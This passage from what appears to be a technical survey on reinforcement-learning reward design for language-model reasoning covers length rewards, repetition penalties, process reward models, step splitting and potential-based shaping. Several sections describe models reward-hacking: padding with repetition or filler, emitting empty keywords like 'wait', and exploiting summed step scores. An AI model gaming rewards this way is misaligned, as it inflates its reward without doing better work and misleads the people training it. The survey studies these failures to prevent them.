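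A model can raise its expected reward by adding text that doesn't make its answer more likely to be right. Between zero and the maximum length, the reward for a correct answer falls by 1 point and the reward for a wrong answer rises by 10, both along the same curve. If the model is right with probability $p$, an extra token therefore raises the expected reward at every length when $10(1-p)>p$, that is, when $p$ is below 10/11, or about 91%. A model with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of −3.34 points at a quarter of the maximum length and −0.16 at three quarters, even if the added text is filler.

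This 91% threshold is the same for all three settings in the table, because the correct reward always falls by 1 and the wrong reward always rises by 10. Useless text alone therefore can't explain why responses were shorter when correct answers earned more. One possible reason is the −10 for reaching the limit. A model that already has a correct answer loses more by reaching the limit if that answer was worth 9 points than if it was worth 5. But any accuracy gained by further thought is also worth more, which favors longer responses. The finding is consistent with risk aversion, though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

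Yeo and colleagues also tried a reward that rose from 0 to 10 with length for correct answers and stayed at 0 for wrong ones. Response length then grew explosively, and benchmark results got worse because the model became less able to finish within the context window.

### Repetition and its penalty

The calculation for filler text explains the reward hacking by repetition that Yeo and colleagues observed on hard questions. On such questions $p$ is low, and repeating text is an easy way to reach a length at which a wrong answer receives only a small penalty. They found that the upward pressure on length was strongest when training accuracy was low, as the calculation predicts.

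Their remedy was a penalty on repeated runs of 40 tokens. A program checks every run of 40 consecutive tokens in the response, and if the same run occurred earlier, each token in the later run gets a penalty of −0.05. A token gets this penalty only once, even if it belongs to several repeated runs. If a model repeats a 100-token paragraph word for word, only the second copy is penalised, for a total of −5. A model could still avoid the penalty by paraphrasing, since only exact repetition counts.

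With the repetition penalty, the Llama model wrote shorter chains of thought and scored better on the benchmarks. The penalty worked best when Yeo and colleagues applied it to the repeated tokens instead of subtracting one total at the end, probably because the update then targeted the text that had caused the penalty.

In PPO, a token's advantage includes rewards that arrive later in the response. A reward that arrives $l$ tokens later is multiplied by $\gamma^l$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The delay makes no difference when $\gamma=1$, but when $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 tokens later counts at 37% of its value and one 1,000 tokens later at less than 0.01%.

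A penalty for repetition should mainly affect the tokens near the repetition, which calls for a lower factor. The reward for the final answer has to reach a decision made thousands of tokens earlier, which calls for a factor of 1. Even with $\gamma=0.999$, a token 7,168 tokens before the end gets less than 0.1% of the final reward. Yeo and colleagues therefore changed PPO's formula so that each kind of reward $m$ has its own factor:

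$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l}\sum_m \gamma_m^{\,l}\,r_{m,t+l}-V(s_t).$$

Here $r_{m,t+l}$ is the reward of kind $m$ that arrives $l$ tokens after token $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. They tested six combinations on the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows percent accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, TheoremQA (university-level science questions), and 1,000 general questions from MMLU-Pro.

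| Factor for the cosine reward | Factor for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
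| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

The discount factor for the cosine reward had the larger effect. With the repetition factor held at 0.99, lowering the cosine factor from 1 to 0.99 reduced the MATH-500 score by almost 10 points and left the model worse than before reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks. The evidence for discounting the repetition penalty is weaker. A repetition factor of 0.999 gave scores 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than a factor of 1 on three benchmarks, but slightly lower on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

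In the runs with a low factor for the cosine reward, the model unexpectedly branched more often, measured by the word "alternatively", and abandoned approaches that didn't lead quickly to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suspect that only the tokens close to the answer still received credit, so the intermediate results leading up to it lost their value. The frequency of a single word is a poor measure of reasoning, because less frequent use of "alternatively" was a sign of trouble in the earlier case of repetition, while more frequent use accompanied lower accuracy here.

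### Paying for length and for reasoning words

In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) included both quantities in the reward. The report is part of STILL, a Renmin University of China project on slow-thinking models, and covers mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 models.

They had noticed that correct responses were much shorter than wrong ones. On AIME 2024, the correct responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged about 7,600 tokens and the wrong ones about 19,400. Hard problems probably explain much of this gap, since they produce both longer attempts and more errors. Chen and colleagues worried that training would nevertheless teach the model to be brief, because short responses earned more on average. Their length reward was meant to prevent this:

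$$R_{\text{length}}=\frac{L}{L_{\max}}+R_{\text{correctness}},\qquad R_{\text{correctness}}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{correct}\\-1&\text{wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A correct response scores between 1 and 2 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so a correct response always scores higher. But on a question the model cannot solve, the best available score is 0, which a response gets by filling the entire window. A response cut off before it gives an answer therefore scores as well as any wrong response can. With group normalisation, if every response in a group is wrong, length alone determines the advantages. For four wrong responses that fill 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the window, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

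The second reward counted what Chen and colleagues call reasoning actions:

$$R_{\text{action}}=\frac{\min(A,20)}{20}+R_{\text{correctness}}.$$

$A$ is the number of times the words "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" occur in the response. Each occurrence adds 0.05, up to a total of 1 at 20 occurrences. Chen and colleagues set this cap so that the model would not simply learn to produce the keywords. The count doesn't measure whether the model verified anything after writing "verify", so 20 empty uses of "wait" earn the full point.

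The length reward lengthened responses more than any other method in the comparison, and the model exploited it. As responses grew, fewer finished within the window, more questions went unanswered, and accuracy fell. The action reward also lengthened responses, but accuracy did not suffer. This may be partly because the action reward is capped at twenty keywords, whereas the length reward keeps rising until the response is truncated. The two rewards also count different things, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the cap. It also provides no evidence that the extra keywords improved the reasoning.

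Chen and colleagues also tried to encourage length without adding it to the reward. One variant trained only on questions whose correct responses were longer on average than the wrong ones. Another compared the longest correct response with the shortest wrong one when the correct one was longer. A third left truncated responses out of training instead of counting them as wrong. All three lengthened responses, the third only a little, and lowered accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that better reasoning causes longer responses, not the reverse. Their results support this for growth that the training setup forces directly. They don't show that longer reasoning never helps, since their 32-billion-parameter base model improved from 2.1% to 37.1% on AIME 2024 while its responses grew longer without a length reward.

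### Length rewards for subjective judgements

Most tests of length rewards use mathematics, where a longer derivation can plausibly lead to a better answer. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied yes-or-no judgements from Netflix's recommendation system, with human annotators' labels as the correct answers. In one task, the model decided whether a user's query broke guidelines on sensitive content, and in another, whether a title from the catalogue suited the user's request.

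Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct label. After about 70 steps, the reasoning began to shrink sharply, and the model's judgements became worse than before training. The researchers call this reasoning collapse and attribute it to guessing, which earned at least as much reward as deliberation. This reward had no penalty for length, so a lower token count can't by itself explain the change. GRPO's division by response length, which favours short correct responses, may have contributed.

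They then tried three length rewards in turn. The first added a bonus that kept rising with length, whether or not the label was correct. The second subtracted an amount for every token by which a response fell short of a target length:

$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}+\lambda\min(0,\,L-L_{\text{target}}).$$

The third paid for length only if the label was correct and the response stayed below the target:

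$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{accuracy}}+\lambda L & \text{if the label is correct and } L<L_{\text{target}}\\ R_{\text{accuracy}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table shows the approximate length in tokens and the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall separately for "yes" and "no" and then averages the two results.

| Reward | Sensitive queries: score | Length | Suitable titles: score | Length |
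|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| Accuracy only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Unlimited length bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Penalty below the target | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Length bonus for correct labels | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

With the unlimited bonus, the model wrote repetitive nonsense up to the maximum of 8,192 tokens. With the penalty for responses shorter than the target, it wrote coherent text of the desired length, but most of the text was filler, and the model guessed at the end. Both rewards score length the same way for right and wrong responses, so the model's reward can rise without its judgements improving.

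The third reward removed this option for wrong answers, which earn 0 at any length. With a target of 1,000 tokens and $\lambda=0.0002$, a correct response of 980 tokens earns almost 1.2. Dong and colleagues describe the bonus as capped at the target, but their formula removes it at that length, so the reward for a correct response falls from about 1.2 at 999 tokens to 1 at 1,000. This may partly explain why the average lengths settled just below the target.

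The gains over the original model, 0.046 and 0.033, are larger than the variation between runs, which stayed below 0.01. It is less certain that they came from more useful reasoning. A correct response padded with filler earns the same bonus as one that needed every token, and Dong and colleagues leave to later work whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its judgement. There is also some doubt about how the results were chosen. According to the appendix, each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on validation data, but several scores are far below that of the untrained model, which an early checkpoint should have roughly matched. The data are proprietary, so other researchers cannot repeat the comparison.

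### Growth without a length reward

Responses can also grow because of how training adds up the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. Tang and colleagues rewarded only accuracy and layout, not length. In the first stage they summed the loss over all tokens, and later they divided each response's sum by its number of tokens.

Averaging the loss over each response's tokens gives every response equal weight, as in the original GRPO objective. Summing the loss gives longer responses more weight, so a correct response of 8,000 tokens contributes eight times as many token updates as one of 1,000 tokens with the same advantage.

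Tang and colleagues compared these options on the 104-billion-parameter model. The chains of thought grew substantially longer with the summed loss, but their length stayed flat with averaging. They argue that summing gives long responses more credit, so the model learns to produce more tokens as a safe way to earn reward.

That account leaves out long wrong responses, which also get a larger total penalty when the loss is summed. The original policy gradient is a sum over tokens too, and it does not favor any length except through the effect of length on the reward. Dr. GRPO drops the division by length to correct a bias, not to make responses longer. The experiment does show that the choice of loss affected length in this setup. Whether summing would lengthen responses elsewhere probably depends on which responses are long, which are correct, and how the rest of the algorithm limits its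 updates.

The growth did not follow difficulty. Tang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer during training even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, which they call "length inertia". When every response to such a question earns the full reward, group normalisation produces no update from that question, so any growth must have come from training on other questions.

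A window of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000 had a similar effect. Responses became nearly twice as long on average, but the reward rose only marginally. The model used the extra room on all problems, not only the difficult ones.

Tang and colleagues still consider the summed loss useful at the beginning, because a base model rarely writes long derivations and has to learn to. Once the 1-trillion-parameter model wrote long chains of thought, they shortened these by sampling several responses to each question, keeping the shortest correct one, and having the model identify and remove redundant passages. They fine-tuned the original base model on the results, then resumed reinforcement learning with the averaged loss. Accuracy on AIME 2026 was 84.2% after the first stage of reinforcement learning, 88.1% after the fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second stage. They also dropped the KL penalty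 in the second stage, so the last gain cannot be credited to averaging alone.

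## Scoring individual reasoning steps

To compute step rewards, a program splits the reasoning into steps, and then a model or a formula scores each step. Mistakes in the splitting carry over into the scores. In the earlier example, a wrong response to 12 × 15 + 7 multiplies incorrectly and then adds correctly. If the program treats both calculations as one step, even a perfect scoring method has to give them the same score.

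### Where one step ends

The simplest way to divide a response into steps is to split it at line breaks. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with responses to mathematics problems and numbers the pieces, partly because the Qwen models being trained already put line breaks between steps. This takes no extra work, but it depends on how the model lays out its text. An equation written over four lines counts as four steps, and two calculations on one line count as one. A model can also increase its number of steps during training just by adding line breaks.

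Marker words such as "wait", "however" and "therefore" often begin a new line of thought. (Chen and colleagues counted such words in their action reward.) A program that splits the reasoning at these words misses every step that begins without one, and it splits in the wrong place when the word is incidental, as in "however large n is".

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* divides a response into steps of about 350 tokens instead of using marker words, and moves each boundary to the next line break. A response has at most 25 steps, so very long responses have longer steps. The paper doesn't test marker words, but it tests step size on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Steps of 150 tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5% to 83.6%. Steps of 650 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 33.9% to 29.0% and lengthened the responses from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens.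 The right size probably depends on the model and the problems, and a step of any fixed size can end in the middle of an argument.

Another approach cuts where a model is unsure what comes next. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, measure this uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities $p(v)$ that a fine-tuned model assigns to each possible next token $v$:

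$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

A token starts a new segment if the entropy at its position exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is as uncertain as a choice among about six equally likely tokens. The idea is that the tokens inside a phrase are easy to predict and the first token of the next phrase is not. The resulting segments contain at most about 20 tokens, so they are phrases, much shorter than a reasoning step. Uncertainty about wording can also start a new segment, for example when "so", "thus" and "hence" would all fit. If the model writes a wrong digit with confidence, no new segment starts there.

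With explicit action tags, the model itself marks the boundaries between steps. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) trains models to answer questions about long documents by writing tagged actions, such as adding a passage to a list of evidence or dropping one. The program can then identify exactly where each action starts and what kind it is. However, the model has to learn the tags, which took 2,000 examples of supervised fine-tuning, and a malformed action earns no positive reward. The designers also have to decide in advance which actions exist. Four actions were enough for collecting evidence, but it is hard to see what short list would cover a mathematical derivation.

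### Process reward models

According to *FreePRM* (2025), most process reward models are classifiers. They read a problem and a partial solution and estimate the probability that the latest step is correct. If $y_k$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_k$ is the model's estimate, training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_k\big[y_k\log p_k+(1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\big].$$

The labels $y_k$ are expensive to collect. Human annotators checked every step of the solutions in PRM800K, a 2023 dataset. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes such human labels as accurate but limited in scale.

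Researchers can label steps by sampling instead of using human annotators. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program compares the final answers with the reference answer. *ReARTeR* (2025) labels a step correct if more than half of the continuations reach the reference answer. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) describes a more lenient rule that requires only one success within a set number of attempts.

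These rules can disagree. If a step on a hard problem is sound but only three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the majority rule labels the step wrong and the lenient rule labels it correct. But the lenient rule can also label a false step correct when the model recovers from its mistakes. If the model recovers from a false step 10% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will succeed in 57% of cases. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies such self-correction as a cause of inflated labels and adds that the labels depend heavily on which model writes the continuations.

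Sampling is also slow. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 more samples before training can use it. *SCAN* (2025) treats this heavy computation and noisy labels as the approach's two main problems.

A large language model can also label the steps directly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares scorers trained on all three kinds of label. When the scorers chose the best of eight responses to a problem, sampled labels gave the highest average accuracy and human labels the lowest. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the mistake in a solution, human labels did best, followed by labels from a language model and then sampled labels, even though the human dataset was the smallest and the sampled dataset the largest.

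The reversal makes sense if the labels measure different things. A sampled label records whether a solution can still reach the right answer, which helps in choosing among responses. It is a weaker measure of whether the step itself is valid. Neither test involved reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain over an outcome-only reward. A scorer that chooses well among finished responses may still fail when a model is trained to maximize its scores.

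### Segment rewards learned from preferences

In ordinary conversation, most phrases are neither correct nor incorrect, and annotators usually record only which of two responses they prefer. Yin and colleagues trained a reward model on such preferences that nevertheless scores each segment. It averages the scores $r_t$ of a response's $T$ segments, and training raises the average of the preferred response $y^+$ above that of the rejected response $y^-$:

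$$e(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad \text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(e(y^+)-e(y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. This needs no step labels, but it constrains individual scores only weakly. If one segment's score rises and another's falls by the same amount, the loss for that pair of responses stays the same. The model can learn which segments matter only because similar ones recur across a large collection of preferences.

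Yin and colleagues then used the scores in PPO. They normalised each score by the mean and standard deviation expected at that position in a response, then divided the result equally among the segment's tokens. The table gives their results for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini Instruct. Scores for AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are percentages of comparisons won, adjusted for length in AlpacaEval 2.0, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

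| Unit that gets a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.89 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 7.58 |

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, segment rewards beat whole-response rewards by 3.9 points on AlpacaEval and 11.7 on Arena-Hard, but by only 0.04 on MT-Bench. Without the normalisation, the Phi3 model's AlpacaEval score fell to 19.64, well below the result for whole-response rewards, so smaller units alone did not help. The gains are weak evidence about mathematics, because the benchmarks test chat and the whole-response baseline uses a learned preference score rather than a check of the final answer.

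### A language model that marks the errors

Xie and colleagues use a large existing model to find the mistakes instead of training a scorer. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, receives the question, a reference solution and the numbered steps, and returns the numbers of the wrong steps. They prompt the judge to assess each step on its own, so a correct calculation that starts from an earlier wrong result does not count as an error.

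Judgements vary between samples, so Xie and colleagues usually collect four critiques of each response. Under their majority rule, a step is wrong if at least half of the critiques list it, and under a stricter rule all four have to agree. Each token then gets the reward

$$R_t=2r-w_t,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $w_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step. Every token in a correct response scores at least 1, and no token in a wrong response scores above 0. The algorithm normalises these rewards over all tokens in the group.

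If each calculation in the four responses from the multiplication example has the same number of tokens, the tokens of the correct responses get an advantage of +0.96, the false multiplication gets −1.35, and the correct addition after it gets −0.58. Ordinary GRPO gave both calculations −1. The addition still becomes less likely, but the false multiplication's penalty is now more than twice the addition's.

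Under this prompt, however, the judge has to list wrong steps only if it considers the solution incorrect. A faulty step in a response that reaches the right answer may therefore go unpenalized, although the formula covers that case.

The next table shows average accuracy in percent on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023, with AIME 2024 included for the two larger models.

| Model | GRPO | One critique | All four agree | Majority |
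|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3-3B | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

The best voting rule differs between models, so quoting the best score for each makes the method look somewhat stronger than it is. The largest gain, 3.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B, is also over a weak baseline, because GRPO had added nothing to the 31.3% that model reached with supervised fine-tuning alone.

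The method needs no labels, but it requires a lot of computing. For each training question, a model of about 70 billion parameters writes four critiques of each of 16 responses, 64 in total, to train a model at most a tenth of its size.

### The gain in the probability of the answer

As described earlier, *Stepwise Penalization* scores a step by how far it raises the model's own probability of the correct answer. For a question $x$, steps $s_1,\dots,s_k$ and a reference answer $a^*$, the average log-probability per answer token is

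$$\ell_k=\frac{1}{|a^*|}\log p_\theta(a^*\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_k),$$

and $\ell_0$ is the value before any reasoning. The score of step $k$ is its gain over the best earlier value:

$$\Delta_k=\max\Big(0,\;\ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big).$$

Suppose the answer is a single token and the reasoning has three steps, the second of which is a mistaken detour.

| Step | Probability of the answer afterwards | $\ell_k$ | Change from the previous step | Score $\Delta_k$ |
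|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.05 | −3.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.92 | +2.08 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.69 | +0.92 | 0.22 |

The third step more than doubles the probability, but it scores only 0.22 because most of that rise recovers what the detour lost. In practice, most steps score close to zero. Before training, only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5.

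The score measures how strongly the text so far points to the correct answer, which isn't quite the same as sound reasoning. A step that states the right number without deriving it could score highly, and correctly ruling out a tempting approach could earn nothing if it doesn't make the correct answer more probable.

Scoring the steps requires no second model or human labelling, but it adds computation. With 16 responses of up to 25 steps each, the program needs up to 400 probability readings per question. Each reading scores a short answer without generating text, so it takes much less compute than a critique.

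### Spreading a length penalty over the steps

The length penalty in *Stepwise Penalization* starts from a target length $L_{\text{target}}$, the median length of the correct responses in the group, so harder questions usually get a longer target. A response of length $L$ above the target incurs a total penalty of

$$P=\lambda\,\frac{L-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}},$$

with $\lambda=1$ in the experiments. The method divides this total among the steps. If $g_k=\ell_k-\ell_{k-1}$ is the change from the previous step, the step's share $w_k$ and its final reward $r_k$ are

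$$w_k=\frac{\exp(-g_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-g_j/\tau)},\qquad r_k=\Delta_k-P\,w_k.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how much the shares differ. Suppose the three-step response above has 1,500 tokens, the target is 1,000 and $\tau=1$. The total penalty is then 0.5.

| Step | Share of the penalty | Penalty | Final reward | Final reward with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 | 2.05 | 1.91 |
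| 2 | 79% | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Most of the penalty falls on the detour, and almost none on the useful first step. The algorithm uses these rewards only in correct responses. It normalises them, sums them over later steps, and combines the result with the ordinary GRPO advantage at a weight of 0.3.

The following results are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

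| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Accuracy reward, penalty on the whole response | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards alone | 45.4% | 4,004 |
| Accuracy and step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Accuracy and step rewards, equal shares of the penalty | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Accuracy and step rewards, shares set by the gains | 53.4% | 3,486 |

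The full method beats the whole-response baseline by 4.8 points, but that baseline includes a length penalty, so the difference does not measure the gain over an accuracy reward alone. Setting the shares by the gains made responses 25% shorter than equal shares did, at the same average accuracy. Most of the accuracy improvement came from combining step rewards with the accuracy reward, since that combination reached 52.5% without a length penalty.

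The advantage was smaller on the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, while its responses shrank from 8,283 tokens to 4,072. A variant of LASER, which rewards only the length of the whole response, reached 66.7% with 4,573 tokens. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME dropped sharply once the weight of the step rewards exceeded about 0.4, probably because the penalty had begun to remove steps that the model needed.

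*SCA* (Tian and Lin, 2026) applies a length reward only to the thinking part of correct, well-formed responses, so the explanation that a user reads does not shrink with the reasoning. It does not score individual steps, so a decisive calculation and a redundant check within the thinking part get the same advantage.

### Rewards for adding and dropping evidence

Gao and Marttinen trained models that build a list of passages before answering. The models can add a passage, drop one, link two by explaining how they fit together, or give the final answer. Fixed rules reject invalid actions, such as dropping a passage that is not on the list. A separate frozen model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, acts as a verifier and scores each addition, drop and link.

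Let $\ell(E)$ be the verifier's average negative log-probability for the correct answer when it sees the question and the evidence $E$. The value of the evidence is the relative reduction in this quantity:

$$V(E)=\frac{\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}.$$

If the evidence lowers it from 2 to 1, the value is 0.5. The reward for dropping a passage is the resulting change in value, which is positive if the passage was misleading.

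Adding a passage is harder to score, because the passage may become useful only when the model finds a second one. Suppose two passages each have a value of 0.05 alone but 0.5 together. The immediate gain from adding the first is only 0.05, so the method also counts the value lost when that passage is removed from the final list. It weights the gain by 0.6 and the loss by 0.4, so the reward for adding the first passage is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.21. The reward for linking the two is the value they have only as a pair, 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.40. The reward for the answer is 1 if it contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

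The algorithm normalises the rewards separately for each type of action and applies the result to that action's tokens. If a response adds a distracting passage and later drops it, training can discourage adding the passage and encourage dropping it. The table shows overall scores on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents.

| Model | Answer reward only | Answer reward plus reward for the final passages | Reward for each action |
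|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8 | 40.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5 | 44.8 | 48.8 |

Rewarding each action improved scores by 4.6 to 5.3 points over the answer reward alone. The middle column is a fairer comparison, because those models used the same tagged actions and were also rewarded for ending with the right passages. Compared with them, rewarding each action still added 3.2 to 4.0 points. The verifier adds little computation, since it reads only the question and the chosen passages, while the training documents run to 64,000 tokens.

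### Which scores need the reference answer

*Stepwise Penalization*, which measures the probability of the correct answer, and *MAVEN* both need a reference answer for every training question. Changing the verifier doesn't remove this requirement. A process reward model trained on sampled labels needs reference answers only to create the labels. Once trained, it scores a step by how plausible the text looks. The segment rewards of Yin and colleagues use no reference answers and reflect what annotators tended to prefer.

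The judge in *CAPO* can work with or without a reference solution. When Xie and colleagues removed the solution from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's average on the mathematics benchmarks fell only from 33.1% to 32.4%, and its average over all seven benchmarks fell from 38.0% to 37.9%. This suggests that a 72-billion-parameter judge can find many of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors without the reference. The result may not hold when the judge is no stronger than the model it judges. Both versions also still checked the final answer against the reference separately.

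*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also removes the need for reference answers in labelling. It trains the scorer using a language model's own probability judgements about the steps. This would allow step rewards for problems that nobody has solved, but if the language model consistently rates a mistake as correct, the scorer could learn to do the same, with nothing to correct it.

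## How step scores add up, and how models exploit the total

Once every step has a score, the training algorithm has to combine the scores into a total, and a poor rule for combining them can favor a flawed solution even when the step scores are accurate. Suppose a process reward model scores two solutions to the same problem. The sound solution has three steps, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The flawed one has seven steps that score 0.9 each and one false step that correctly scores only 0.1. Adding the scores gives 2.6 for the sound solution and 6.4 for the flawed one, so training on these sums makes the flawed solution more likely.

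Reinforcement learning sums step scores by default, so when every score is positive, each extra step raises the total. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same problem outside language, where a bonus given at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending.

Averaging ranks the two solutions correctly, with 0.87 for the correct one and 0.80 for the false one, but more padding reverses the order. The false solution gets the higher average once it has more than 23 steps scored 0.9 in addition to the false step.

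The minimum step score is 0.8 for the sound solution and 0.1 for the false one, and padding can't raise the 0.1. Needless steps that score well don't lower the minimum either, so a correct solution can contain any number of them without lowering its reward.

### Paying for changes in the score

Another rule pays each step for the change it makes. If $s_0$ is the score before any reasoning and $s_k$ the score after step $k$, the step earns $s_k-s_{k-1}$, and the total is

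$$(s_1-s_0)+(s_2-s_1)+\dots+(s_K-s_{K-1})=s_K-s_0.$$

When each step's reward is the change in score, the rewards telescope, meaning that the intermediate scores cancel in the total. A step that leaves the score at 0.9 earns nothing, and a fall followed by an equal recovery earns nothing overall. The gains in *Stepwise Penalization* also telescope, adding up to the best log-probability reached minus the starting one, however many steps the model takes.

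This total still depends on the last score, so a model could profit from ending on a sentence that the scorer likes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of reward without this weakness, potential-based shaping. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, which for a language model is the question plus the text so far. Moving from state $s$ to the next state $s'$ earns an extra reward of

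$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For tasks that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds the condition that every final state has a potential of zero. The extra rewards in a response of $T$ moves then telescope to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

All responses to a question start from the same state $s_0$, so shaping changes each response's total reward by the same amount. The best policy for choosing what to write next therefore stays the best, even if the potential measures progress poorly.

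In the example, suppose the question has a potential of 0.5, each later potential is the score of its step, and $\gamma=1$. If the false step comes fourth, the shaping rewards are as follows.

| Solution | Rewards for the steps | Reward on ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +0.4, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| False | +0.4, 0, 0, −0.8, +0.8, 0, 0, 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The totals are equal, so only the accuracy reward separates the two solutions. The step after the mistake earns 0.8, but the model can't raise its total by making mistakes and recovering from them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about loops in general, where single moves may earn positive rewards but no policy can raise its total by looping.

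Shaping can still affect how fast a model learns. With $\gamma=1$, the shaping rewards from any state $s$ to the end add up to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the model writes next. An algorithm that adds up all later rewards therefore uses the potential as a baseline, and a well-chosen potential makes the updates less noisy.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any change to the original reward, other than rescaling it or adding a term in the difference form, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the task.

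### Conditions that language-model training breaks

The theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the state, that the shaping term and the original reward use the same discount factor, and that the learner maximises the total reward. The basic version also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a pretrained, frozen potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes along with the policy. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time, but only if the rewards keep the difference form and use each state's potential at the time of the visit.

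Many step rewards also omit the final deduction. If the false solution in the table kept its last potential of 0.9, its total would again depend on the scorer's rating of the last step. Responses that reach the maximum length need the deduction too, because otherwise a model could avoid it by writing until it is cut off.

Group normalisation is harder to reconcile with the theorem. If an algorithm subtracts a mean $\mu$ from the reward of every step, a response with $K$ steps loses $K\mu$ in total, so the number of steps matters again. *TACO* (2026), which rewards an agent's tool use with a difference of potentials, proves the telescoping result in its appendix, but notes that it applies the reward under GRPO's normalisation and that its potential is only approximate. It therefore presents the proof as an argument for the form of the reward and does not claim that the whole algorithm preserves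 the best policy.

### Needless steps, single words and emoji

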